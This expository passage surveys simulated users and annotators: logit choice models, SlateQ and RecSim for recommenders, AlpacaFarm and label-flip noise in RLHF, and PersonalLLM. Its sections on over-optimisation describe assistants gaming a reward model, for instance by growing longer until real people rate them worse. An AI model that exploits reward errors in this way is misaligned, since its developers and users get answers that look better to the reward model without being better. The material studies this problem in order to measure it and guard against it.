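Suppose a viewer's interest is 0.5 in cooking, 0 in chess and −0.5 in football, the list has one video on each, and V₀ is 0. The exponentials are 1.65 for cooking, 1 for chess, 0.61 for football and 1 for no click, which sum to 4.26. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the viewer a 39 per cent chance of clicking the cooking video, 24 per cent for chess, 14 per cent for football and 24 per cent for no click.

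Each session starts with a budget of 200 units of time. A video takes 4 units from the budget, minus about 1.06 for each point of quality, on a scale where topic averages run from −3 to 3. If the viewer clicks on the cooking video and its quality turns out to be −1, it takes about 5.06 units, whereas a video of quality +1 would take about 2.94. A list without a click takes 0.5 units. Sessions last longer when the videos are good, because good videos use up less of the budget.

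The viewer's interest I in cooking then changes by 0.3 × (1 − |I|) × |I|, which is 0.075 when I = 0.5. It rises with probability (1 + I)/2, or 75 per cent, and falls otherwise. If it rises to 0.575, the probability of clicking on cooking in an identical list goes from 39 to 41 per cent.

This transition rule was invented for the experiment and has some odd consequences. A viewer who is neutral about chess will never come to like or dislike it. If a viewer dislikes football, watching a football video usually deepens that dislike, however good the video is.

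### Valuing a whole list

Most recommenders of the time were myopic, maximising only the viewer's immediate response. SlateQ tries to maximise engagement over the whole session by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions lead to the most total reward. This is difficult because each action is a list of videos, and a catalogue of only 100 videos allows almost four million lists of four, far too many to try.

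SlateQ uses the choice model to reduce the value of a list to the values of its items:

Q(s, A) = Σᵢ P(i | s, A) · Q̄(s, i)

Here s is the viewer's current state and A is the list. Q̄(s, i) is the long-run value of item i, meaning the engagement from watching it plus the expected engagement in the rest of the session. The sum includes "no click", which also has a long-run value. The program only needs to learn the values of single items, because the choice model gives the probabilities used to combine them into the value of a list.

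The formula requires two assumptions besides known click probabilities. A viewer must pick at most one item from each list, and the engagement and the change in the viewer must depend only on the item picked. The list then affects the future only by changing the click probabilities. The first assumption suits YouTube, where people watch one video at a time and returning to the list counts as a new choice. The second is more doubtful because, as Ie, Jain and colleagues concede, an unclicked thumbnail may make someone curious about a subject. They still consider the assumption a reasonable simplification.

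An example from their paper shows why the choice model matters. An item's score is exp(V), and no click has a score of 1 and a value of 0. Video *a* has a score of 2 and a value of 0.8, while videos *b₁* and *b₂* each have a score of 1 and a value of 1. A list of *a* and *b₁* has an expected value of (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.65, and a list of *b₁* and *b₂* has an expected value of (1 × 1 + 1 × 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. The best list leaves out the most clickable video because that video would take clicks from more valuable ones.

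This conclusion relies on IIA. If *b₁* and *b₂* are near-duplicates, showing both will attract hardly more clicks than showing one. The second list is then worth about 0.5, and the recommender should have included *a*. A recommender that plans with plain logit may therefore fill its lists with near-duplicates.

### Results in simulation and on YouTube

Ie, Jain and colleagues evaluated each recommender on 5,000 simulated viewers. They also ran a version in which the viewers followed a "cascade" model instead of the choice rule that SlateQ assumed. These viewers scanned the list from the top, and their attention fell by 35 per cent with each position. The table shows average engagement per session.

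| Recommender | Viewers choose as SlateQ assumes | Viewers scan from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Random lists | 159.2 | 159.9 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | 163.6 |
| SlateQ, simple version | 168.4 | 166.8 |
| SlateQ, best version | 174.6 | 167.6 |

The best version of SlateQ beat the myopic recommender by 5 per cent with the right choice model, but by only 2.4 per cent with the wrong one. The simple version kept its lead with the wrong model, probably because it relies less on the choice model. It learns the value of the lists it shows, while the best version searches for the optimal next list throughout training. In a separate comparison, a method that learned a value for each of 1,140 possible combinations of topics scored 164.2, against 170.7 for SlateQ, and took about six times as long to train.

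These simulations show that SlateQ can find a long-term benefit where one exists, but not that one exists on a real website, because the researchers made good videos lengthen sessions so that planning ahead could help. The robustness test was also fairly mild. The viewers who scanned from the top had the same interests as the others, and those interests changed in the same way, so the test covered the effect of an item's position but not mistaken assumptions about viewers' tastes or how those tastes change.

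The live experiment on YouTube lasted three weeks and involved a small fraction of users. The control group had YouTube's existing myopic recommender, and the other group had the simple version of SlateQ, with the same inputs and neural network design. The researchers trained SlateQ on YouTube's logs, not in the simulator, and took the click probabilities from YouTube's prediction model. Engagement time was consistently higher with SlateQ, with daily gains of roughly 0.2 to 1.2 per cent, judging by the published chart.

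In simulation, the same version had beaten the myopic recommender by 1.3 per cent. Nobody had fitted the simulated viewers to YouTube's, so the similarity between the two results is probably a coincidence. The experiment is good evidence that the decomposition works at scale, but not that the transition model is right, because the researchers measured engagement rather than changes in viewers' interests. Three weeks may also be too short to show such changes. Hsu and colleagues cite research in which the effects of advertising on users' responses emerged over months.

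### Does one choice rule fit everyone?

SlateQ's viewers have different interests, but they all choose by the same rule. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, tested this common practice on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They selected 2,461 people who had rated films throughout 2008 to 2010, trained five recommenders on the first year, and simulated the other two in 24 steps of 30 days. At each step, each recommender offered ten films, a choice rule picked some of them, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the result. They compared 14 choice rules, such as taking the top two films, taking two at random, or picking each film with a probability that falls with its position.

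One measure was the share of steps in which at least one simulated pick matched a film the person rated in those 30 days. It never averaged more than 4.2 per cent, which is unsurprising with almost 14,000 films and about two real ratings per step. The other measure compared the mix of genres in each person's simulated and real histories, using the same divergence as the travel diary study. When the recommender suggested films similar to those a person already liked, the rule with the best average score was the best match for only 25.8 per cent of people and the worst of all 14 for 5.7 per cent.

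Ungruh and colleagues show that many of the people with the lowest scores under the best rule would have scored higher under another. To some extent this is bound to happen when one picks out the people for whom a rule did badly. They do not identify what sort of people the best rule misrepresented.

The figure of 25.8 per cent also exaggerates the problem, because several of the 14 rules are the same formula with different settings, and near-identical rules split the first places. A more serious difficulty is that the rules pick different numbers of films. The winning rule picks the film in position n with probability exp(−1.4n). Taken literally, this means about one film every three months, while the real people rated about two a month. A simulated viewer who watches almost nothing keeps nearly the same mix of genres as in 2008, and so scores well. Among the rules based on position, the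 genre match gets steadily worse as the number of picks rises. The rule with the most picks, about 3.4 per step, had the worst genre match with this recommender and the most hits on films people really rated.

The researchers acknowledge that the number of picks affects both measures, so their results may reflect differences in how much people watch more than in how they choose. They also tried giving each person the rule that had fitted that person best. With the two other personalised recommenders, this raised the average genre score from 0.873 to 0.875 and 0.878. Even this small gain may be overstated, because they chose each person's rule using the same two years.

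MovieLens records ratings but not the lists from which people chose. Hazrati and Ricci (2022), in *Learning Choice Models for Simulating Users' Interactions with Recommender Systems*, used both lists and clicks from an online shop selling sports and health products. Their data cover 935 frequent customers and 250,000 lists of 12 recommendations, and 95 per cent of the lists led to no click. The researchers fitted a logit with a no-click alternative, and CatBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. They then simulated the next five months by having each model choose from the lists that customers had really seen. After every month, they retrained each model on its own simulated choices.

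CatBoost was better at predicting individual choices, getting 16 per cent right against 11 per cent for logit. But logit reproduced the customers' overall behaviour much better. Its typical error in the Gini index, which measures how strongly choices concentrate on a few products, was 0.007, compared with 0.082 for CatBoost. Its error in the average list position of the chosen products was 0.57 places, compared with 2.22.

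The main reason is probably that Hazrati and Ricci drew each logit choice at random according to the model's probabilities, but for CatBoost they always took the item with the highest predicted probability. Always taking the top item gives all the clicks to a product that is only slightly more likely than its rivals to be clicked. CatBoost might have done as well as logit if they had drawn from its probabilities too, so the result supports simulating random variation in choices more than it supports logit.

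The replay has two other limitations. Some of its inputs came from a summary of the whole dataset, including the months to be predicted. The lists were also fixed, so the recommender could not react to the simulated clicks, and the study did not test the feedback loop that researchers build tools like RecSim to simulate.

### Unrealistic users as probes

RecSim was not meant to be realistic. Hsu and colleagues did not expect anyone to deploy a recommender trained in it, and they advised against using their example viewers as general benchmarks. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) objected that RecSim's users and items were too simple and that it lacked the data to make their distributions accurate. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents another simulation toolkit, says researchers still use simulation partly because companies don't share their working recommenders.

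A simple simulator can still show under what conditions an algorithm works. In one RecSim example, the viewers' interests are hidden, and the recommender can cater to the average viewer or experiment to find out what each one likes. When topic mattered much more to viewers than quality, the best experimenting algorithm achieved a click rate of 25.2 per cent, against 17.6 per cent for the one that catered to the average. When topic mattered less, the rates were 9.8 and 9.6 per cent. Another example tests whether an algorithm can detect a slow benefit despite a lot of noise. Its items range from "chocolate", which is engaging at once, to "kale", which is less engaging but slowly raises satisfaction.

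Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, apply the same idea to auditing. They argue that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and that deliberately simple users can reveal more about the recommender. They connected simple simulated users to a large commercial recommender that chooses from millions of items. Each user started with a random item, on average at the 50th percentile of popularity, and then clicked random items in lists of ten. The first click raised average popularity by 33.5 percentile points, and after 50 clicks the average was at the 83rd percentile. Since these users had no preferences, the shift towards popular items must have come from the recommender.

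Other test users chose by a logit with popularity as the only attribute. The recommender responded to their tastes, but less so over time. Those who liked popular items got very popular ones at the first step and slightly less popular ones later, while those who avoided popular items got more popular ones as the steps went on.

Simulated users need to be realistic when the conclusion depends on how real people behave. Random clicking can reveal that a recommender favours popular items, but not how much this changes what people watch, because people ignore most suggestions. A developer also cannot use RecSim's example to decide whether experimenting is worthwhile on a particular website without knowing how strong its users' tastes are. Extreme test users are useful for finding rare harms, such as a food recommender encouraging people to skip meals for dessert when they are among the few prone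 to doing so. But a recommender may also respond strangely to a click history that no person would produce, and fixing that would not help real users.

### Viewers built from language models

The toolkits of 2019 to 2021 reduce a video to a few numbers, while recent simulators give its title and description to a language model. For example, *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) shows a simulated user each page of recommendations as text and reveals a longer description after a click.

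In *SimUSER* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025), a language model reads a real person's ratings and proposes five personas, each with an age, an occupation and personality traits. The system keeps the persona under which the model rates items from that person's history highest relative to items from other people's histories. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then plays the persona. It reads captions describing the thumbnails, decides what to watch, rates it, and moves to the next page or leaves. A memory of earlier items influences later decisions, so it takes the place of RecSim's transition model, but nobody has specified or estimated how tastes change.

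Language models tend to respond favorably to everything, so the prompt also assigns each simulated user one of three levels of pickiness, based on the real person's average rating. This verbal instruction is a rough substitute for calibrating the utility of "no click".

Bougie and Watanabe tested 1,000 simulated users. When half of the items in a test were ones the real person had rated, the simulated users classified 79 per cent of the MovieLens films correctly, compared with 69 per cent for Agent4Rec, an earlier simulator. The results of the harder tests are difficult to interpret. When only two of the 20 items were real, the published accuracy was 68 per cent, but the published precision and recall imply about 93 per cent. Answering "no" every time would be 90 per cent accurate. When the simulated users predicted MovieLens ratings on a five-point scale, their typical error was 0.50, compared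 with 0.76 for Agent4Rec. Some of this accuracy may come from the language model's training data, because famous films and opinions about them are common on the internet.

GPT-4o also rated how human the simulated users' behaviour looked, giving SimUSER 4.4 out of 5 on MovieLens and Agent4Rec 3.0. This is weak evidence, because behaviour can look human to a related language model without matching what any particular group of people would choose.

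The most relevant check used 55 past A/B tests, in which a company showed different versions of its food recommendations to different groups of real users. SimUSER's estimates of how many pages people would visit correlated better with the actual results than those of two earlier simulators. Bougie and Watanabe report that users visited an average of 3.87 pages when they chose the recommender's settings using SimUSER, compared with 3.26 when they used a standard offline accuracy measure and 3.21 with the original settings. Unlike the tests on MovieLens, these comparisons concern how people respond to a change in the recommender. However, the data are proprietary, and a rank correlation only shows that the simulator tends to put the versions in the right order, so its estimates of how many more pages people will visit could still be far off.

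## AlpacaFarm: simulated annotators for training assistants

Simulated users can also supply data for training an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers start with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. They have it write two answers to each of many instructions and ask people which is better. They then train a reward model on these choices and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

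The reward model is a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network computes each answer's utility, called its score. Developers fit it by maximum likelihood. They don't have to list an answer's attributes beforehand, because the network takes the text itself as input.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes n answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses the scores to change the assistant itself, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

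Human judgements make experiments with these methods expensive. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford University paid crowdworkers $3,000 to compare answers to 10,000 instructions, and $242 each time they evaluated a model on another 805. Comparing ten training methods at several settings each would take many such rounds. AlpacaFarm replaces the crowdworkers with language models, which cost about $12 per 1,000 comparisons instead of $300.

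### Thirteen annotators and random flips

AlpacaFarm has 13 simulated annotators, each a prompt to an OpenAI model. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older model. The prompts differ in format and in the examples they contain, and two of them tell GPT-4 to prefer long or short answers. The sampling temperature is 1, so an annotator can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers.

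When the annotators label training data, the program also reverses 25 per cent of the labels at random by replacing half of the judgements with the toss of a fair coin, which halves the cost. It does not flip labels for evaluation, where random flips would pull every win rate towards 50 per cent (a true 70 per cent would become 60) without changing the ranking of the models.

Dubois and colleagues first checked individual judgements and found that the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers on 65 per cent of pairs, while another crowdworker agreed with that majority on 66 per cent. The crowdworkers were fairly uniform because the researchers had hired only people who agreed with them on more than 70 per cent of test questions. They also dropped one person whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That person may well have been clicking at random,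 but the exclusion raises the remaining group's agreement with GPT-4.

A judge that shares people's preferences but applies them carelessly can have the same agreement rate as one that consistently prefers something else. Taking a majority vote helps only the careless judge. The majority of four simulated annotators still differed from the majority of four people on 38 per cent of pairs, so much of the disagreement was probably not random.

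The second check covered the whole procedure. The researchers trained models on simulated feedback and ranked them with simulated annotators, then trained models on human feedback and ranked them with people. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation was 0.94 when the researchers included only models they had trained themselves, which excluded GPT-4 and ChatGPT, among others.

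These correlations rest on few comparisons. The published win rates cover ten models, of which the researchers trained six. Two of those six learned only from example answers, without pairwise feedback, so only four methods tested whether simulated feedback could replace human feedback in training. Those four came out in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

The simulation reproduced the ranking of the methods better than it reproduced their win rates. PPO won 47 per cent of comparisons against Davinci003 when the researchers trained and tested it with simulated annotators, and 55 per cent when they used human annotators for both. Someone relying on the simulation would have correctly identified PPO as the best of the methods but wrongly concluded that it lost to Davinci003.

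### Over-optimisation

AlpacaFarm's most instructive result is about over-optimisation, in which an assistant's answers get higher scores from the reward model but worse ratings from people. When Dubois and colleagues trained on feedback from people or from the noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation increased. With a single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0, which always gives the same verdict, the win rate kept rising. Under that prompt, best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO, although PPO had the higher win rate with human feedback, at 55 per cent to 51.

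Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured this effect with a different kind of simulated judge. A large reward model, which they called the gold model, played the human and always preferred the answer to which it gave the higher score. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised against those. Since the gold model can score any answer, they could follow "true" quality throughout. For best-of-n sampling they found

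gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the assistant's output has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The score rises at first at a rate set by α, peaks at d = α/(2β), and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it also made accurate predictions for n up to 60,000.

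A reward model's score is true quality plus an error, so picking the highest-scoring answer tends to select one with a large positive error. Suppose true quality and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 answers then has an average score of 2.5 and an average true quality of 1.25. For the best-scoring of 1,024 answers, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3. In both cases, half of the apparent gain is error.

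But true quality still rises in this example. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors explain why results fall short of expectations but not why they get worse. Quality usually falls only if the errors are larger among the unusual answers that strong optimisation finds. Length is a likely source of such errors. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers preferred the longer of two answers 62 per cent of the time, and best-of-16 sampling raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. A reward model trained mostly on short answers may keep rewarding extra length well past the point where readers stop preferring it.

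Wrong labels make the reward model's errors larger. Random flips would cancel out in an unlimited dataset, but with 10,000 comparisons the model learns some of them as if they were real preferences. Dubois and colleagues confirmed that the flips were the main cause of over-optimisation in their simulator. The win rate kept rising with n when they used 13 annotators without flips, but over-optimisation appeared when they used one GPT-4 annotator with flips.

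AlpacaFarm tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 per cent, and chose 25 because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation. Its success in reproducing over-optimisation is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the rate had first been measured in people.

AlpacaFarm's own measurements suggest that its flip rate is too high. One judgement differed from the majority of three others from the same source 35 per cent of the time for people, 10 per cent for the single GPT-4 annotator, 26 per cent for the pool without flips and 43 per cent for the pool with them. If all pairs are equally hard to judge, a flip rate of about 12 per cent would have matched people, yet even 17.5 per cent was not enough to produce over-optimisation. The extra flips may be compensating for some other feature of human judgements that the pool lacks.

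Noise is not necessary for over-optimisation either, since Gao and colleagues' labels had none. Their reward models were mostly much smaller than AlpacaFarm's, and had more errors for optimisation to exploit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, once with perfect labels and once with labels drawn from a Bradley–Terry model. In both cases the achievable gain grew roughly as

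√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation no longer helps and may do harm. More data helps only slowly. By this formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the achievable gain by about 12 per cent. In their theory, noise lowers the guaranteed gain but leaves the shape of the relationship unchanged.

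Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train the assistant directly on the comparisons, although the study used GPT-4 in place of human judges.

A simulator that is good for comparing training methods can be a poor source of training data. Dubois and colleagues asked people to rate models trained on each kind of simulated feedback. The PPO model trained on the noisy pool won 43 per cent of comparisons with Davinci003, slightly less than the 44 per cent it would have won with no feedback. The model trained on the single GPT-4 annotator won 50 per cent. The consistent annotator is therefore the better choice for training an assistant, but developers need a simulator that makes mistakes to learn when to stop optimising on human data.

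Language-model judges are still fairly consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that they repeated their own verdicts 86 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, but agreed with one another only 76 per cent of the time. The choice of judge may therefore matter more than the randomness in a single judge's verdicts.

### Constant flips and logit noise

AlpacaFarm flips the simulated annotator's choice with the same probability for every pair of answers, whereas in a random utility model that probability varies from pair to pair. The table shows the percentage of pairs for which each kind of judge picks the better answer.

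| Utility gap between the answers | Judge who flips 25% of the time | Logit judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 62 |
| 1 | 75 | 73 |
| 2 | 75 | 88 |
| 3 | 75 | 95 |

The flipping judge is implausibly accurate on close calls and implausibly inaccurate on obvious ones. When the gap between two answers is 0.1, a researcher who wants the usual 80 per cent chance of showing which is better would need about 30 verdicts from the flipping judge and about 3,100 from the logit judge. A test with constant flips can therefore make small improvements look far easier to detect than they are.

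In AlpacaFarm the contrast is less extreme, because the 13 annotators already disagree with each other, probably most often on close pairs. But even when all 13 agree, a quarter of the training labels are wrong. Odds of 75 to 25 correspond to a utility gap of 1.1, so a reward model that fits such labels well has to score an excellent answer only 1.1 above a terrible one. This may be one reason Dubois and colleagues had to set PPO's penalty for moving away from the original model to 0.002 in simulation but 0.02 with human feedback. They attribute the difference to the scale of the rewards and warn that such settings do not carry over from simulation to people.

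Flipping a fixed share of labels at random has nevertheless remained popular. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used rates of 25 and 35 per cent, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still calls the method a standard protocol.

Noise rates in human data vary too widely for 25 per cent to serve as a general figure. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used software that flags suspicious labels, and estimated noise of 4, 39 and 48 per cent in three human-labelled datasets. The true rates may be lower, because such software can easily mistake a minority opinion or a close call for an error.

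### Labels drawn from a reward model

Other researchers produce logit noise by scoring each answer with a large reward model and drawing the label with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that training a small reward model to imitate a large one resembles training a large one to imitate people.

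Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, raised the scale of such a judge from 0.5 to 10, and its error rate fell from 38 to 5 per cent. The error rate also depends on the answers being judged. If their quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a judge with a scale of 1 labels 67 per cent of random pairs correctly. If the standard deviation is 2, the same judge labels 78 per cent correctly, because the gaps in quality are larger. An error rate measured on one assistant's answers therefore may not apply to another's.

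The noise also affected which training method worked better. The usual Bradley–Terry reward model did better when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. With more errors, it did worse than a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer will win without using the answer it is compared with. A researcher who tested the two methods only on clean labels would therefore have recommended the one that copes worse with noise.

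Another of their results may depend on the type of noise. Reward models learned more when each comparison paired answers to two different questions. Sun and colleagues explain that such pairs tend to differ more in quality, so the judge labels them more accurately. That advantage would vanish if the judge flipped labels at a constant rate, because its accuracy wouldn't depend on the gap in quality. It might also vanish with human judges, who would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a mediocre recipe, whereas a reward model can easily score both.

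*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) used a simulated judge to study which pairs of answers a developer should ask people to compare. The judge was a reward model built on Gemini Pro and fitted to real human comparisons, while the assistant's own reward model used the much smaller Gemini Nano. For each question, the assistant wrote 100 answers and selected two for comparison. The best method picked two answers that each had some chance of being the best of the 100, and it needed far fewer comparisons than random selection to reach high win rates.

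The evaluation of each method averages the judge's choice probabilities instead of drawing votes, which removes one source of randomness. However, the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the assistant's reward model assumes the same formula, so the experiment shows how much careful selection helps when that assumption is true. If people's errors depend on the wording or order of the answers, a method that selects uncertain pairs could select the pairs on which people are least reliable.

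### B-Pref and the limits of Boltzmann rationality

Robotics researchers call the logit model *Boltzmann rationality*, after the physicist whose formula has the same shape. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, used it as the starting point for a set of deliberately imperfect judges. A simulated teacher watches two short clips of a robot and says which is better, and a learning algorithm trains the robot on these answers. The simulator knows the true reward of every moment in a clip, so the researchers can measure exactly how well the robot has learned. They tested six teachers, most of which depart from perfect judgement in one way:

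| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Chooses by logit with a scale of 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses 10 per cent of its answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the clips are nearly equal |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The Stoc and Mistake teachers, which correspond to logit noise and constant flips, both often made the algorithms perform poorly. The Skip and Equal teachers did much less harm, and they were more useful than the Oracle on the difficult task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Forcing a choice between two equally good clips produces a label with almost no information, which the algorithm then treats like any other. Similarly, AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers marked about 18 per cent of their preferences as only slight, but Dubois and colleagues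 gave these the same weight as the rest.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call B-Pref a promising step but object that its irrationalities aren't based on human data or research on cognitive biases. They argue that a realistic model must reflect who is judging, in what setting, and how the person changes during the interaction. A tired expert, for example, might become less careful over an afternoon, whereas the Mistake teacher's error rate stays at 10 per cent. They concede that simple models are popular because they keep learning tractable. They pose research questions but don't build a better simulator, so their paper doesn't show how much the missing realism would change a test.

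Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested a more specific objection, that the logit model mishandles similar options. They showed people a grid with an obstacle in the middle and asked them to choose a path to the goal. One group chose between equally long paths on the left and right, and 47.5 per cent went left. A second group had the same two paths plus two more on the right that were similar to the original right-hand path. Under IIA, the left path's share should have fallen to 23 per cent, but 41 per cent chose it.

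Their alternative, called LESS, divides the weight of each path by a measure of how many similar paths there are:

P(i) ∝ exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ s(i, j)

Rᵢ is the reward of path i, and s(i, j) is the similarity between paths i and j. If the three right-hand paths count as identical, each gets a third of its former weight, and the left path keeps its 47.5 per cent share. The observed 41 per cent is closer to this prediction than to logit's, but only 37 people saw the larger set, so the true share could be anywhere from about 25 to 57 per cent. A nested logit with λ at about 0.24 would match the observed figure exactly. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against plain logit but much weaker evidence for LESS in particular.

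This objection matters less for AlpacaFarm than for robots, because AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators choose between only two answers and there is no third option to distort the odds. The problem returns when a simulated judge picks one answer from a long list, or when a robot has to infer a person's goal from the path they chose among many similar ones.

### Inconsistency with a direction

Constant flips and logit noise both assume that errors have no systematic direction. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) present evidence that people's inconsistencies do have one. They analysed two public datasets in which people rated similar or identical items more than once on a scale from 0 to 100.

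Some changes in people's ratings look like pure noise. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 at different times, presumably because nobody has a firm view on such a reply. Other changes depended on wording. Another person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, but gave 0 to a reworded version of the request. Ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17 per cent of cases.

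In the dataset on harmful prompts, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When the researchers removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not have corrected this, because the inconsistent ones tend to rate prompts as less harmful.

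Part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the scale itself, because someone who rates every dangerous prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has room to vary. Some verdicts would also have changed if the researchers had removed the same number of people at random, and the stricter verdict is not necessarily right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators produces better reward models.

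They accept that random utility models suit some of this variation. If a person chooses answer A in 75 per cent of contexts, it is reasonable to treat that as a weak preference for A. But the choices alone don't show whether the person has a weak preference, has no opinion, or is reacting to the wording. A more elaborate noise model could include an effect of wording or order, but estimating that effect requires data with repeated questions. Lasting differences in taste between annotators are a separate problem, covered in the section on personalised assistants.

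The result of a test can depend on whether errors are random or favour one answer. Suppose 55 per cent of people prefer answer A to a longer answer B. If 10 per cent of the votes are reversed at random, A still wins with 54 per cent. If instead 10 per cent of the voters pick the longer answer whatever their opinion, A's share falls to 49.5 per cent and B wins. Collecting more votes makes A more likely to win in the first case, but in the second it makes B more likely to win even though most people prefer A.

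Training makes this worse, since a reward model that learns to favour length will pass the bias on to the assistant. Combining several reward models, which *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found effective against random flips, may help less here because all of them learn the same bias. Shared biases might also explain why AlpacaFarm needed more random noise than people show before it reproduced over-optimisation. The simulated annotators also tended to favour whichever answer came first, so AlpacaFarm shuffles the order of each pair, which turns that bias into random noise. Shuffling doesn't randomise a preference for length, because the longer answer is still longer in second place.

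## Personalised assistants tested on users with different tastes

A personalised assistant adapts its answers to the person using it. Testing one requires users with lasting differences in taste, as in mixed logit. AlpacaFarm is unsuitable because it pools the verdicts of its 13 annotators and treats their disagreements mostly as noise. Two recent test beds include lasting differences in taste but leave out the noise.

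### Users made from ten reward models

In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) collected 10,402 open-ended prompts and had eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, answer each one. They used models that were all strong at the time because they wanted answers of similar quality, so that a preference for one over another would be a matter of taste.

They then had ten publicly available reward models score every answer. A simulated user's utility for an answer y is a weighted sum of the ten scores:

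V(y) = w₁RM₁(y) + w₂RM₂(y) + … + w₁₀RM₁₀(y)

The scores serve as attributes, and the weights are the user's taste coefficients. Since the weights differ between users, this is a random-coefficient model like mixed logit. But utility has no random error term, so a user always picks the answer with the highest V, as in a mixed logit with an infinitely high scale.

Suppose a user gives weight to only two of the ten reward models, and these two score three answers as follows. The last two columns show the answers' utilities under two different sets of weights.

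| Answer | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 | Utility, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Utility, weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| C | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.52 | 1.28 |

The PersonalLLM user always picks A with the first set of weights and B with the second. Answer C comes a close second both times and would win if the weights were equal. A logit user with the first set of weights and a scale of 1 would instead pick A 42 per cent of the time, C 35 per cent and B 23 per cent.

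The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how even the weights are. When α is large, every user weights the reward models nearly equally, so users agree with one another. When α is very small, each user has practically the same preferences as a single reward model. Zollo and colleagues used α = 0.05 for their main experiments. At that value, a user's heaviest reward model gets at least 70 per cent of the weight on average, so most simulated users have preferences close to those of one of the ten reward models.

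It is doubtful that those ten reward models represent different tastes, because developers usually train a reward model to predict what people in general prefer. When two reward models disagree about two good answers, they may have been trained on different data, or one of them may be wrong. Six of the ten also come from just two developers.

The formula also adds the scores without rescaling them, although reward models have no common unit. If model 2's scores in the example were ten times as large, the user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would pick B instead of A.

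### How much should simulated users disagree?

Zollo and colleagues measured how much the choices of 1,000 simulated PersonalLLM users varied. They compared these users with persona prompting, in which they gave one of the reward models descriptions of 500 people and had it score the answers for each person. The most popular answer won a majority on only about half of the prompts among the PersonalLLM users, compared with nearly 90 per cent with persona prompting. At least five of the eight answers were at least one user's favourite on roughly 60 per cent of prompts, compared with about 30 per cent with persona prompting.

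This was a fairly weak form of persona prompting, because reward models are trained to score answers, not to play characters. There were also half as many personas as simulated users, so an unpopular answer was less likely to get any votes.

Variety alone doesn't make a population realistic. If the users had picked at random, each answer would have got about an eighth of the votes, and the population would have looked even more varied. To know whether half or 90 per cent is closer to the truth, we would need to know which of these answers real people choose.

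In another, more informative check, the simulated users disagreed more about prompts containing words such as "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than about questions beginning with "who", "when" or "where". Real people would probably show the same pattern, which random choices would not produce.

### Matching opinion polls

Zollo and colleagues compared the simulated users with human data only once, using OpinionQA, a collection of opinion-poll questions and Americans' answers to them. The simulated users picked answers to the same questions, and as a population they scored 0.839 out of 1 for representativeness.

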